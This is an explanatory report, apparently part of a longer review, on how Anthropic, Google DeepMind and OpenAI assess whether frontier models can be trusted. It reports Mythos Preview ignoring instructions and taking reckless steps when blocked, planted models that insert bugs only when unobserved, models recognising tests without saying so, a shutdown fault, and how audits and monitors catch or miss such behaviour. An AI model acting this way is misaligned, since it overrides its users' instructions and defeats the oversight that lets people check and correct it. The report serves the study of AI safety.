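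The company relied more on its staff's experience of using early versions of Mythos Preview for real work, where there was no test for the model to recognise. But ordinary work may never produce the strange or extreme situations in which a model would misbehave.

This use revealed the model's most serious known fault. When Mythos Preview met an obstacle, it sometimes ignored its instructions and took reckless steps to finish the task. The most worrying early cases came from complex internal use, not from Anthropic's evaluations, and the company admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. The main training change described in the assessment was therefore a response to behaviour in use, not to analysis of the model's internals.

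After those changes, Anthropic still had to consider whether the model had harmful tendencies that nobody had seen. There might be none, the model might have hidden them, or the audit might never have triggered them. Anthropic relies mainly on tests in which the model proved bad at keeping secrets, and on its staff's varied use of the model in real work, though anyone who thinks trust requires looking inside the model would expect internal evidence to be decisive. Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies of this kind.

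The company then lists reasons to think serious harm is unlikely through each of six possible routes, and rates each reason. The table groups these 21 reasons by type.

| Reason to think serious harm unlikely | Times rated moderate | Times rated weak |
|---|---|---|
| The model probably has no tendency to do it | 6 | 1 |
| Monitoring, and review of data and computer use | 2 | 5 |
| Security controls | 1 | 1 |
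| Staff do not rely on the model's unchecked work | 1 | 1 |
| The harm would be limited even if it happened | 1 | 0 |
| Training discourages deliberate underperformance | 0 | 1 |
| Better safeguards will exist in future | 0 | 1 |

The steering result gives some support to the claims about the model's tendencies, alongside audits, training records and experience in use. Interpretability has a more explicit role in the final row, where Anthropic hopes future research will produce better methods that help protect later models, but rates this as weak.

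The row about unchecked work is directly relevant to trustability. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily, but the company writes that no critical part of its research depends on the model's work without human review. So its confidence that the model is safe to use depends partly on people not trusting the model's unchecked outputs.

Anthropic had also tested its auditing process on models it had deliberately made misaligned. In the most recent exercise, the audit missed a model that put bugs into code only under conditions the audit did not reproduce, but separate monitoring detected the bugs. Auditors had found misaligned models in all the earlier exercises, although in one, an automated audit succeeded only 7 times out of 10. This record is a good reason for Anthropic to combine audits with monitoring and to claim only moderate confidence.

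The company also tries to prevent repairs from making its checks less reliable, a danger Amodei raised when he compared interpretability to a test set. It does not train its models directly against monitoring of their activations. When an audit reveals a fault, engineers build a separate test to judge possible repairs, so that the audit remains independent. That independence is imperfect, because audit findings still influence what the engineers change. A technical error also let the scoring system see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results.

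Even a sound verdict on Mythos Preview might not hold for its successor. Small details of a model's final training can change its behaviour, so Anthropic expects to repeat the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly alter the result.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's clearest practical use of internal evidence is in probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. The probes assess individual requests rather than the whole model, so Google can use them without knowing whether the rest of the model is sound. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained Gemini 2.5 Pro's shutdown fault without using internal evidence.

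OpenAI seems to have based its main decisions of 2026 on what its models did or could do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it paused staff access to a model for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. As with Mythos Preview, people found the problem by using the model. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

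In August, OpenAI linked the pace of its development to early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* includes wider monitoring of models' written reasoning among its safeguards. OpenAI has also added results on how well such monitoring works to its system cards, including older ones for GPT-5 and o3.

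A model's written reasoning can reveal more than its final answer, but it may leave out what determined that answer. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text completely and accurately describes how it reasons. Internal methods could help to reveal what the text omits, as they did when Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning them.

By September, OpenAI wanted a more formal basis for its decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in other industries.

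The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Interpretability could help an investigation even if it identified only the cause of that incident. To support a claim that the next training run is safe, the company would also need to know what share of problems its methods catch.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring as the company's main ways of managing risk. Monitors can use activations, as Google's probes do, but can also work from text and actions alone.

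Also in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. The work of three bears fairly directly on trust. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviours such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

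The fourth organisation, Goodfire, is the interpretability company, and its task is closer to debugging. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That would be a sensible use of Goodfire's skills, but a hospital could not treat the findings as an independent assessment of the model.

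OpenAI evidently values those skills. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire turned down the acquisition, which counts in favour of its independence, but readers of its published findings should still know that the company it is assessing recently tried to buy it.

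The other assessors also work under restrictions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research can publish its conclusions and explain which questions it could not assess. But OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. If that evidence is removed, outsiders deciding whether to trust the model will have to rely on Apollo's judgement.
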